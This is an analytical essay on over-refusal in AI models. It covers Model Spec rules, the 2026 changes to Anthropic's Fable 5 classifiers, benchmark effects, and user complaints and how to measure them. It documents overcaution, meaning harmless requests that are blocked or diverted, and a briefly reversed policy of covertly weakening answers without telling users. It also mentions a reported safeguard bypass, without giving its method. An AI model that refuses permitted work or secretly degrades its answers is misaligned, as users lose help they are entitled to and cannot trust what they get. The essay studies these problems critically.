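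OpenAI made safe completion the standard refusal style in the Model Spec in September 2025. Anthropic's drug rule for Fable 5.1, a year later, is similar. Under that rule, Claude should describe overdose signs and dangerous combinations but not give specific doses or timings. For those, it can refer people to harm-reduction websites.

Partial answers help users who need only the safe part, but a count of refusals misses any permitted details that such answers leave out.

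### Rules and judgment

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec is the clearest attempt so far to reduce the number of detailed rules. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values:

- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what people want and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
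- Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and how certain it is.
- Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.
- Care means paying attention to those affected and doing work that people can rely on.

Under the new text, the model should adapt its style to each person's preferences. Some stronger defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular point of view. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach these values.

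The reorganization changed the document's layout more than the limits it set. Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The instructions to love humanity and be curious no longer had their own sections. Mowshowitz regretted this change, arguing that they were never just matters of style.

The case for relying on judgment is that no list of rules can anticipate every request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take on more consequential work, they need to understand human intentions and values so that they can handle situations their instructions do not address.

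Detailed instructions can also make a capable model worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic shortened the instructions for its programming tool because its newest models work better with fewer of them. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic explained that examples tend to constrain these models. Breunig suspects a similar reason for the change to Claude's search instructions. The old version prescribed one search for a single fact and three to five for a medium task, and Claude may have followed the numbers too literally. The new version calls for as many searches as a good answer needs.

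These examples concern the quality of work, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules. But they suggest how an old restriction could cause more problems without anyone changing it. An earlier model might often have ignored a badly worded rule where it made no sense, while a newer model that follows instructions more faithfully could apply it every time.

Anthropic has relied more openly on judgment in its constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The 2023 version was a list of principles. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic mostly explains why it wants certain behaviour, and keeps a short list of absolute limits. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision, if anything, increased the difference.

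OpenAI defended detailed rules in March 2026. It argued that intelligence can't settle which values should prevail when people disagree, though it can replace rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. It added that a model rarely has information about who is asking or what other safeguards exist, so specific rules make its behaviour more predictable. It also said that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would decide for itself what to refuse.

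Firm rules are also easier to test. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, and noted for each one what would count as compliance. A second model graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The comparison is slightly unfair to older models, because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules.

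Even the best of these models failed about one test in nine, so putting a rule in the Spec does not guarantee that models will follow it. The tests also can't identify outdated rules, because fewer than three conversations per clause are too few to show whether a particular clause still makes a difference.

Developers combine the two approaches. Under the Opus 4.8 prompt, Claude should decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". The prompt also bans writing or explaining malicious code, "even for legitimate purposes". A teacher who wants to show students how an old computer virus worked might get help under the first instruction but not the second. The ban is easier to check because anyone can see whether Claude explained the code, while people could disagree about whether the risk was concrete.

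Firm rules are also easier to loosen than broad values learned in training, because a developer can delete a single rule and test what changes. Outsiders can track them more easily too, because a model guided by values can become more cautious while its written rules stay the same.

### What the published documents leave out

Anthropic publishes only one version of the main prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search switched off. It acknowledges that other chats use versions it does not publish. The prompts for its programming tool, Claude Code, and its office assistant, Claude Cowork, are not public either.

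Rules can therefore seem to disappear when Anthropic has only moved them. The Fable 5 prompt described how Claude could end an abusive conversation after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention this, but when Willison asked the model about it, the model described a procedure and attributed it to a separate block of instructions. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one was specific. If it was right, Anthropic moved one of the seven rules counted above as deleted.

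Other instructions appear only when something triggers them. The Opus 4.8 prompt lists five kinds of reminder that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder". Anthropic inserts some of them when a classifier detects a problem. The published prompt doesn't include the reminders' text. According to the prompt, Anthropic will never use a reminder to reduce Claude's restrictions. This protects Claude from users who pretend to be Anthropic, but it also means these reminders can only make Claude more cautious.

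The Model Spec has similar gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves out much of the surrounding product, including monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed the product to route distressed users to other models. The Spec also omits many details of training and some internal policy distinctions.

Neither company's documents list the rules its classifiers apply, so neither count includes changes such as Anthropic's rewriting of Fable 5's biology classifier. The documents also omit some changes in behaviour, such as the unannounced rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion that Dai and colleagues found.

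Developers also seldom publish the reason for a deletion. Breunig wanted to see the data behind Anthropic's removal of the rules on dependence, but the prompts show only that the text is gone. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists on writing such documents. Each company therefore decides for itself what to record. Without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a developer removed a rule because it did too little good, because training had made it unnecessary or because it was bad for business.

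## A case in detail: the Claude Fable 5 safeguards, June to December 2026

AI companies usually disclose little about their safety classifiers, but Anthropic announced several changes to Fable 5's classifiers and explained most of them. Over six months, it widened some restrictions and narrowed others.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a large safety margin, most biology blocked and hidden limits on frontier AI work | More blocked than with earlier models |
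| 10–11 June | Anthropic replaces the hidden limits with visible ones | Probably more blocked |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend the model | No access for anyone |
| 1 July | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More blocked in routine coding |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | Far fewer blocked in biology |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but a wider safety margin |
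| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | No comparable figure |
| 30 November | Pause in general release of new frontier models | None for existing models |

### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released one model in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5, which has extra classifiers around it, went to everyone else. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

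When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, perhaps slightly less well, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who use the API get no answer unless they have set up a fallback, so a false positive can halt their programs.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits the damage when somebody finds a small gap in the filter, because the requests just inside the boundary are mostly harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

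In July, Anthropic listed which cybersecurity requests it wants to block. It divides them into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. Security professionals do this too, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better identify them.
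- Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.
- Benign uses include debugging, fixing known flaws and studying for a security certificate. Anthropic does not intend to block these, and attributes any blocks to the safety margin.

Anthropic would prefer to allow the harmless requests inside the margin, so blocking them is over-refusal even though the company chose to accept it.

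In biology, the margin covered nearly the whole subject. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

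Anthropic released the model with a crude biology filter rather than wait for a more precise one. It acknowledged in the system card that it had put coverage ahead of precision.

It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate among biologists could be much higher, since this figure averages over all sessions.

Complaints began immediately, and people at Anthropic accepted part of the criticism. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product, conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

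*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, defends the company's choice. It calls Fable's refusal to discuss its own system card annoying, but argues that the public would never have gotten the model without these filters, so the realistic alternative was to use Opus in every session instead of in 5% of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with filters, but it doesn't show that the filters had to be this broad.

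### The hidden limits and their reversal

The system card also described a fourth restriction, on requests about building frontier AI. It covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

Under this restriction, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user, according to the original text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal state or slightly adjusting its weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

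Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested it would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

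Most of this anger concerned the secrecy. The Interconnects essay called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not built a similar one for AI research. Users who see a block can rephrase the request or try another model, but those who get a deliberately weakened answer may assume the model can't do better, or rely on the answer without knowing that it is poor.

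Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy by 10 June, the day after the launch, and revised the system card on 11 June. It kept the restriction itself, but flagged requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic said it had hidden the limits partly to avoid false positives. People can find the boundary of a visible safeguard by changing a request slightly until it is no longer blocked, so the developer has to block a wider area around the harmful requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no clear signal, so the developer can block a smaller area. Anthropic said this had allowed it to launch quickly "with very few false positives".

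If this is right, being open with users about a restriction means blocking more harmless requests than a hidden restriction would for the same protection. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish false positive rates for the two versions. The 0.03% estimate covers all affected requests and doesn't show how many were harmless. A determined attacker could also detect a hidden limit by comparing Fable's answers with those of another model.

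Hidden limits also make false positives harder to find and correct. Users can't report mistakes they don't know about, and a benchmark that counts refusals would record a weakened answer as help. The hidden version might have had fewer false positives in June, but they might have taken longer to fix.

### Outside tests before the suspension

Several organisations tested Fable 5 in its first days, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Each tester had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the service that users received, in which Opus 4.8 answered some questions.

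Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical and academic tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

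The gap on GPQA Diamond is 37.6 percentage points, which means that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly on more than a third of the questions. These are exam questions, so most of the refusals were probably false positives. But the fallback made up for nearly all of them, since the combined service still came second. A person taking the same exam in Anthropic's app would have seen the notices but little other difference.

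The fallback seems to have helped less with longer work. Agents' Last Exam tests models on long tasks whose results a computer can check. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Some science tasks triggered the cybersecurity or biology filter partway through, and Opus 4.8 took over.

Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the service passed 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took part. The switch may not explain the whole difference, because the diverted tasks may have been harder. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, behind 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the overall rate would have been about 21%, so refusals may have been counted differently for the 35% figure than for the scores.

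Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 still came first. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic had begun to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic wanted the data partly to identify the filters' false positives.

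These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 5% because the tests contain far more science and security questions than ordinary use does.

### The reported bypass and the new classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

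The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic investigated and found that weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

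Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish how many more.

The direct safety benefit of this restriction was probably small. An attacker could find these flaws with another model, including Anthropic's fallback, Opus 4.8, although its own safeguards might stop some requests. Anthropic's published list of low-risk uses that it would often like to allow includes finding flaws that other models can also find.

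There are still reasons to close such a gap. Somebody might extend a minor bypass into a serious one, and Anthropic may not have foreseen every use of the technique. The classifier also helped resolve the dispute with the government, so it may have greatly benefited users who had lost access to the model. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This suggests that the old safeguards were already strong, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

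This episode resembles the incident in the fear-of-blame account. A publicised failure led to a new restriction within three weeks, although it had revealed little danger. But the pressure came from a government that had made the product unavailable, and Anthropic had to satisfy that government whatever its own staff thought of the risk. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as minor.

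Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of such bypasses, which could make it easier to leave a minor one alone.

### How Anthropic narrowed the biology filter

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, 59 days after the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the work in five steps:

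1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates blocked content from allowed content. They described harmless uses in detail so that the classifier could exempt them.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on this data.
5. They checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

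The first step matters because the rules determine the training examples. If the rules classify all of biology as suspect, a question about a blood test becomes an example of what to block, and more training on the same rules would only teach the classifier to block it more reliably.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, and health professionals could use it for more clinical work. The filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

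Anthropic defends the remaining restriction by pointing out that useful and dangerous research can look the same. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A filter can't determine from a request about the toxin alone whether the person wants a medicine or a poison.

The 85% figure counts fallbacks, which include requests that Anthropic meant to divert as well as false positives. It doesn't show how well the new classifier separates the two. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, and 100 of them were ones that Anthropic wants to keep from Fable 5. These invented figures show two ways to reach the same reduction:

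| | Harmless requests diverted | Requests rightly diverted | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New classifier that separates requests better | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| New classifier that is mainly less sensitive | 90 | 60 | 150 |

In the second row, users benefit greatly and safety stays the same. In the third, 40 requests that should have been diverted now reach Fable 5. Anthropic's description of its method suggests a result closer to the second row, because the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier instead of just making it less sensitive. But a check that the classifier "generally" blocks harmful content could still pass if the classifier missed some more harmful requests than before.

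The announcement gives no figure for harmful requests missed before or after the change. It also omits the false positive and true positive rates, so outsiders can't calculate Youden's J. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold some of this, because a list of what the filter misses would help attackers, but it could publish the two overall rates without revealing individual examples.

The model that answered blocked biology requests had also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better fallback model means a false positive hurts users less, even if the filter is no more accurate.

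### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic now let everyone use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. This may have undone part of the restriction added in July. Anthropic continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers do this more often than defenders.

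Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cybersecurity, but it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

These claims seem to conflict, because a wider margin should block more harmless requests. A more accurate classifier or the decision to allow searches in source code could explain both. But Anthropic had also described false positives differently over the summer. In its explanation of the Fable 5 safeguards, they were harmless requests that the filter blocked, including those in the safety margin. In the Fable 5.1 system card, they were uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". If the second definition leaves out deliberate blocks in the margin, a developer could widen the margin and report fewer false positives while blocking users just as often as before.

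Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards triggered by mistake less often than those of Fable 5 at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also offered. Users who switched to Fable 5.1 therefore probably met fewer blocks if they came from Fable 5, but more if they came from Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 brought little improvement for cybersecurity specialists. Its filters work in two stages. A detector monitors the main model's internal state during every conversation and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI system, which examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. The filters triggered consistently on Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity skill, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8.

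Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again with strong filters in biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents these filters as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone, and directs specialists to the company's expanded verification programmes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the system sends "many queries" in both subjects to less capable models, a description too vague to compare with the June rates.

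Flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, as they had when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic had upgraded Fable twice since then, so users whose cybersecurity requests were wrongly flagged now lost more by being switched to Opus 4.8 than they had in June. A count of blocks would not reflect this, because the number could fall while the loss from each block grew.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Facing a similar choice in June, it had released Fable 5 with a filter it knew was too broad, because waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The pause avoids launching another model with an overly broad filter, but everyone goes without the new model in the meantime, including people whose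 requests no filter would have blocked.

### What one case can establish

The biology update shows that a developer can narrow a major restriction on a leading model within two months. It is a stronger example than the deletion of a style rule because Anthropic narrowed the filter even though it considered the potential harm catastrophic. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim that restrictions accumulate, which is that developers never loosen a safety rule.

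But the biology filter was unusually easy to narrow. Anthropic had described it as temporary from the first day, knew it blocked far too much and had staff working on a replacement. Users saw a notice each time it triggered and could complain. An old batch of refusal examples in a model's training data has none of these advantages. This case provides no evidence about restrictions that nobody has promised to revisit, which are more worrying.

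Anthropic also narrowed its restrictions without dropping any of the subjects they covered. Fable 5.2 still had both biology and cybersecurity filters. A count of restrictions would therefore show almost no reduction between June and November, although people with everyday biology questions had regained most of their access.

The order of events is weak evidence about causes. Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives before most users had tried the model, so it might have rewritten the biology filter even if nobody had complained. The reversal on hidden limits is easier to attribute to protest, because the company apologised and changed the policy within about a day. But that change only required making the restriction visible, which is much easier than making a filter more accurate.

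Six months of one product family also cannot show whether over-refusal grows across generations. Fable 5 began with the largest safety margin Anthropic had ever used, so some later improvement was likely. The restrictions loosened between June and November, but they were still tighter than those of earlier Claude models, which blocked only a narrow part of biology.

Almost all the evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic, and the outside tests described here predate the suspension. Repeating Vals AI's GPQA Diamond comparison on Fable 5.2 would show how many harmless science questions the filters still block, because it separates Fable's own answers from the fallback's. To find out whether the narrower filters also miss more harmful requests, testers would need a second set of prompts that the June version correctly blocked.

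## What user complaints can and cannot show

Complaints cover tasks that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. In September 2025, mccoyb reported on the programming forum Hacker News, in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, that Anthropic's programming tool would not write out a common software licence. A filter stopped the answer with the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". In May 2026, freedomben reported on the same forum, in *Tell HN*, getting the same message for a closely related licence and reproducing it four times. Anyone may copy these licences word for word, and the requests don't sound alarming, so a test built from alarming prompts would miss the problem.

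Complaints can also show what users lose when an answer is interrupted. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users of Google's developer site complained that it had begun erasing whole answers instead of just stopping partway. Both count as one refusal on a benchmark, but erasing the answer also takes away the text already written.

Some complaints reveal changes that the model's developer never announced. In 2025, Jack Darcy, a Brisbane software developer working on a platform for trauma victims, noticed that the safety filter settings no longer seemed to work in Google's newly released preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*. Dai and colleagues found unannounced changes by repeating the same tests, but only in subjects they had chosen in advance.

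A single complaint can show that a fault exists if other people can reproduce it. Complaints are much less reliable for judging how common the fault is or whether it is growing, because the people who complain are not typical users.

### Who complains, and about what

People angry about a refusal are more likely to post than people who rephrased the request and moved on. In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush complained that Claude had become difficult to work with and included a poll. Of 168 votes, 36% were for "way too preachy and pushes back too hard", 14% for a problem once or twice and 39% for no problems. The voters had chosen to open an article with that headline, so a smaller share of all Claude users were probably unhappy.

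A survey can reach users who would never post a complaint. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 26 of the 170 frustrations that users described (15%) concerned over-refusal or blocked creative work. Only made-up answers came up more often. But this is a share of frustrations, so it doesn't show how many users had no frustrations.

One person's experience also depends on luck and the subject. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help Grush with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. *RefusalBench* found a steep rise in protein design refusals from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, but Grush, who had the fewest problems with those two models, probably would not have noticed it. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government after the dispute over Fable 5, but had no direct evidence.

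Some groups run into restrictions far more than others. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found that dissatisfaction often followed what users saw as tighter limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play. One user complained that an update "won't let me do ANY romance like it used to". Some of the refusals users complained about may have followed company policy.

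Attention also follows launches, as it did with Fable 5, and a new version annoys people for many reasons besides refusals. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how model releases affect opinion on Reddit, therefore separates complaints about refusals from complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and unreliable answers. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which compares early and late posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, found that frustration with updates grew much more than concern about restrictions. Posts expressing frustration with product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8% of the total, while posts about censorship or content policy fell from 5.9% to 5.4%. Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers, a smaller category, rose from 1.7% to 2.8%.

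People who stop using a model usually don't complain. In some of the conversation logs that Kireyev studied, a refusal made users less likely to send another message. If the worst-affected customers leave, the developer will receive fewer complaints even though it hasn't fixed anything.

### The Gemini app in August 2026

*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a critical blog post from The AI Downside, reported that an update around 26 August had tightened the filters in Google's Gemini app. It also reported that the app's Google Play rating had fallen from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, citing the app-tracking site MWM.

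The app's overall rating almost certainly did not fall that far. According to AppGoblin's *Google Gemini*, the app had 40.7 million ratings in July, with an average of 4.57, and was gaining about 646,000 a week. If every rating counts equally, lowering the average by 0.8 stars would take more than 11 million one-star ratings. Even if every new rating were one star, that would take about four months, but the blog post appeared 13 days after the update. Tech Dev Notes, another tracker, recorded a fall of 0.01 stars in a week with 638,300 new reviews. The lower average probably covers only recent reviews or those of one version.

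Average ratings of that kind swing widely. In June, MWM had reported a fall of almost the same size, from 3.66 to 2.87 stars, after a different update, and blamed it on made-up answers and bugs. Shapiro (2026), in *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?*, reported that Gemini users in August also complained about endless loops of text, lost context, replies in the wrong language and tighter usage limits. A fall in the rating therefore doesn't show that users were objecting to the filters in particular.

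Ratings also depend on which users the store asks for them. AppFollow's *Google confirms Play Store bug causing review drops, fix coming May 5th* describes a Google Play bug that stopped apps from showing rating prompts in spring 2026, which reduced the number of new ratings. Satisfied users may seldom rate an app unless asked, so a bug like this could lower the average new rating even if the app stayed the same. Google planned to start releasing a fix on 5 May, so the bug probably does not explain what happened in August.

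The evidence that the filters themselves became stricter is suggestive but weak. Users in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* also describe aggressive filters that block more than questionable content. But AI Studio is a separate product, and one of these users had trouble only on the desktop version of the site, which suggests a technical fault rather than a new policy. Complaints about Gemini's filters also began before August. In a Google Play review from 12 May, quoted in ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini*, a user objects to Gemini's "so called 'safety filters'".

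Google could settle the question by comparing how often its filters blocked similar requests before and after the update. Outsiders would need answers saved before the update.

### A poetry book and an outdated copyright rule

In early September 2026, a Hacker News user reported that Claude had blocked an attempt to convert a public-domain poetry book to text. Another user, smitop, said that the error came from a copyright filter and that the book had entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026. Smitop suggested that Anthropic probably doesn't remove works from the filter when their copyright expires. The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026) quotes the comment. The explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the block lost its justification when the copyright expired, without anyone at Anthropic making a decision.

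Anthropic's written rule has a similar problem that anyone can check. The Fable 5.1 system prompt, from September 2026, exempts songs and poems first published before 1929. US copyright in works of that period lasts 95 years from the end of the year of publication, so the cutoff moves forward a year every January. In May 2025, NYKevin (2025) correctly gave it as 1930 in *Almost always copyrighted ???*, a reader's comment on the technology news site LWN. The cutoff for 2026 was 1931, so the prompt's date, which would have been right in 2024, was two years behind when Anthropic published it.

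The written rule would not have allowed poems from a book first published in 1930 either, although such a book entered the US public domain in January 2026. Anthropic may have chosen an early date deliberately, because copyright lasts longer in some other countries. If it only meant to follow US law, it could have told Claude to subtract 95 from the current year, since the same prompt, as Willison points out, has a slot for the current date. That rule would never go out of date.

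The blocked software licences are better documented than the poetry book, because the users posted the exact error and the two reports came eight months apart. One user, mccoyb, also found that Claude could write out the licence once the whole text was in the prompt. This would fit a filter for protected text recited from memory, though the error message doesn't include a reason.

### How people react to a refusal

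Experiments can show how much of a complaint comes from the way a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to judge eight chatbot replies each. The researchers assigned each request a harmless or malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a light-hearted book or to rework them to offend people.

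GPT-4o wrote five kinds of reply in advance: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of safer information, a vague partial answer that never mentions refusing, and a full answer. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

They liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered positive ratings by less than half as much as bare refusals did. A developer could therefore receive far fewer complaints by replacing refusals with vague answers, even if users got little more of the help the developer's policy allows.

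In a study that assigned participants a motive to role-play, the motive had little effect overall. But participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than those with a harmless motive did to a mistaken one. An angry complaint is therefore poor evidence that the refusal was wrong. Because the participants were only playing a role, they may have reacted differently from someone who needed the answer for work.

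*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals unrelated to safety. Each of 599 people rated 18 answers, and in most groups some were refusals. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. When four were refusals, a reason made no clear difference. Explanations may therefore reduce complaints least among the people a model refuses most often.

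### When the tone changes

The tone of model refusals has changed over the past few years. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and classified the wording of their refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026, the figure was between 0% and 4%. OpenAI's refusals also became more critical of the request and more likely to steer the user towards something else. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited the company's rules.

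Suppose two versions of a model wrongly refuse the same ten requests in 10,000. The older version apologises and says it can't help, while the newer one calls the request harmful. A user who switches to the newer version may feel accused and report that the developer has tightened its policy, although the refusal rate hasn't changed. This is plausible but untested, because Li and colleagues did not ask users how the refusals felt, and all of their prompts were harmful. The most critical option in Grush's poll combined preachiness with pushing back too hard, so the results don't show whether voters objected to tone or strictness.

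### Turning complaints into rates

A developer that wants to count complaints needs to give users a fixed way to report them. Workalizer's *Gemini's Content Filters* describes Gemini's feedback form, which lets users attach a screenshot and technical logs so engineers can look up what happened. The form has to keep the same place and wording, because a more prominent button would produce more reports even if the model hadn't changed.

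An open call for complaints is useful for finding faults but not for measuring how common they are. In July 2026, Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, asked people on X what Google should have fixed long ago. He received more than 1,700 replies by the next morning, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). Only people who saw the post could answer, and they could read one another's replies first.

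The developer then has to convert the number of complaints into a rate. Unstar's *Google Home After Gemini* (2026) counted complaints about Google's app for household devices. Complaints that mentioned Gemini tripled from 12 in April to 37 in August, but total complaints also rose, from 123 to 289, so the share mentioning Gemini rose only from 9.8% to 12.8%. For complaints about refusals, the best denominator is the number of requests, which the developer knows but outsiders usually don't.

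In this invented example, the model wrongly refuses 0.2% of all requests in every month:

| Month | Requests | Wrong refusals | Share that lead to a complaint | Complaints | Complaints per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 million | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| July, with twice as much use | 200 million | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 20 |
| August, after critical news coverage | 200 million | 400,000 | 2% | 8,000 | 40 |

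Complaints double in July only because use has doubled, and the rate per million requests corrects for this. It doesn't correct for users' greater willingness to complain in August.

To correct for that as well, the developer has to sample the refusals. Suppose the model refused 800,000 requests in August. Reviewers check 400 of these, picked at random, and find that the developer's policy would have allowed 200 of them. About half of all refusals were therefore mistakes, which gives about 400,000 wrong refusals, or 2,000 per million requests. With a sample of 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 1,800 and 2,200 per million.

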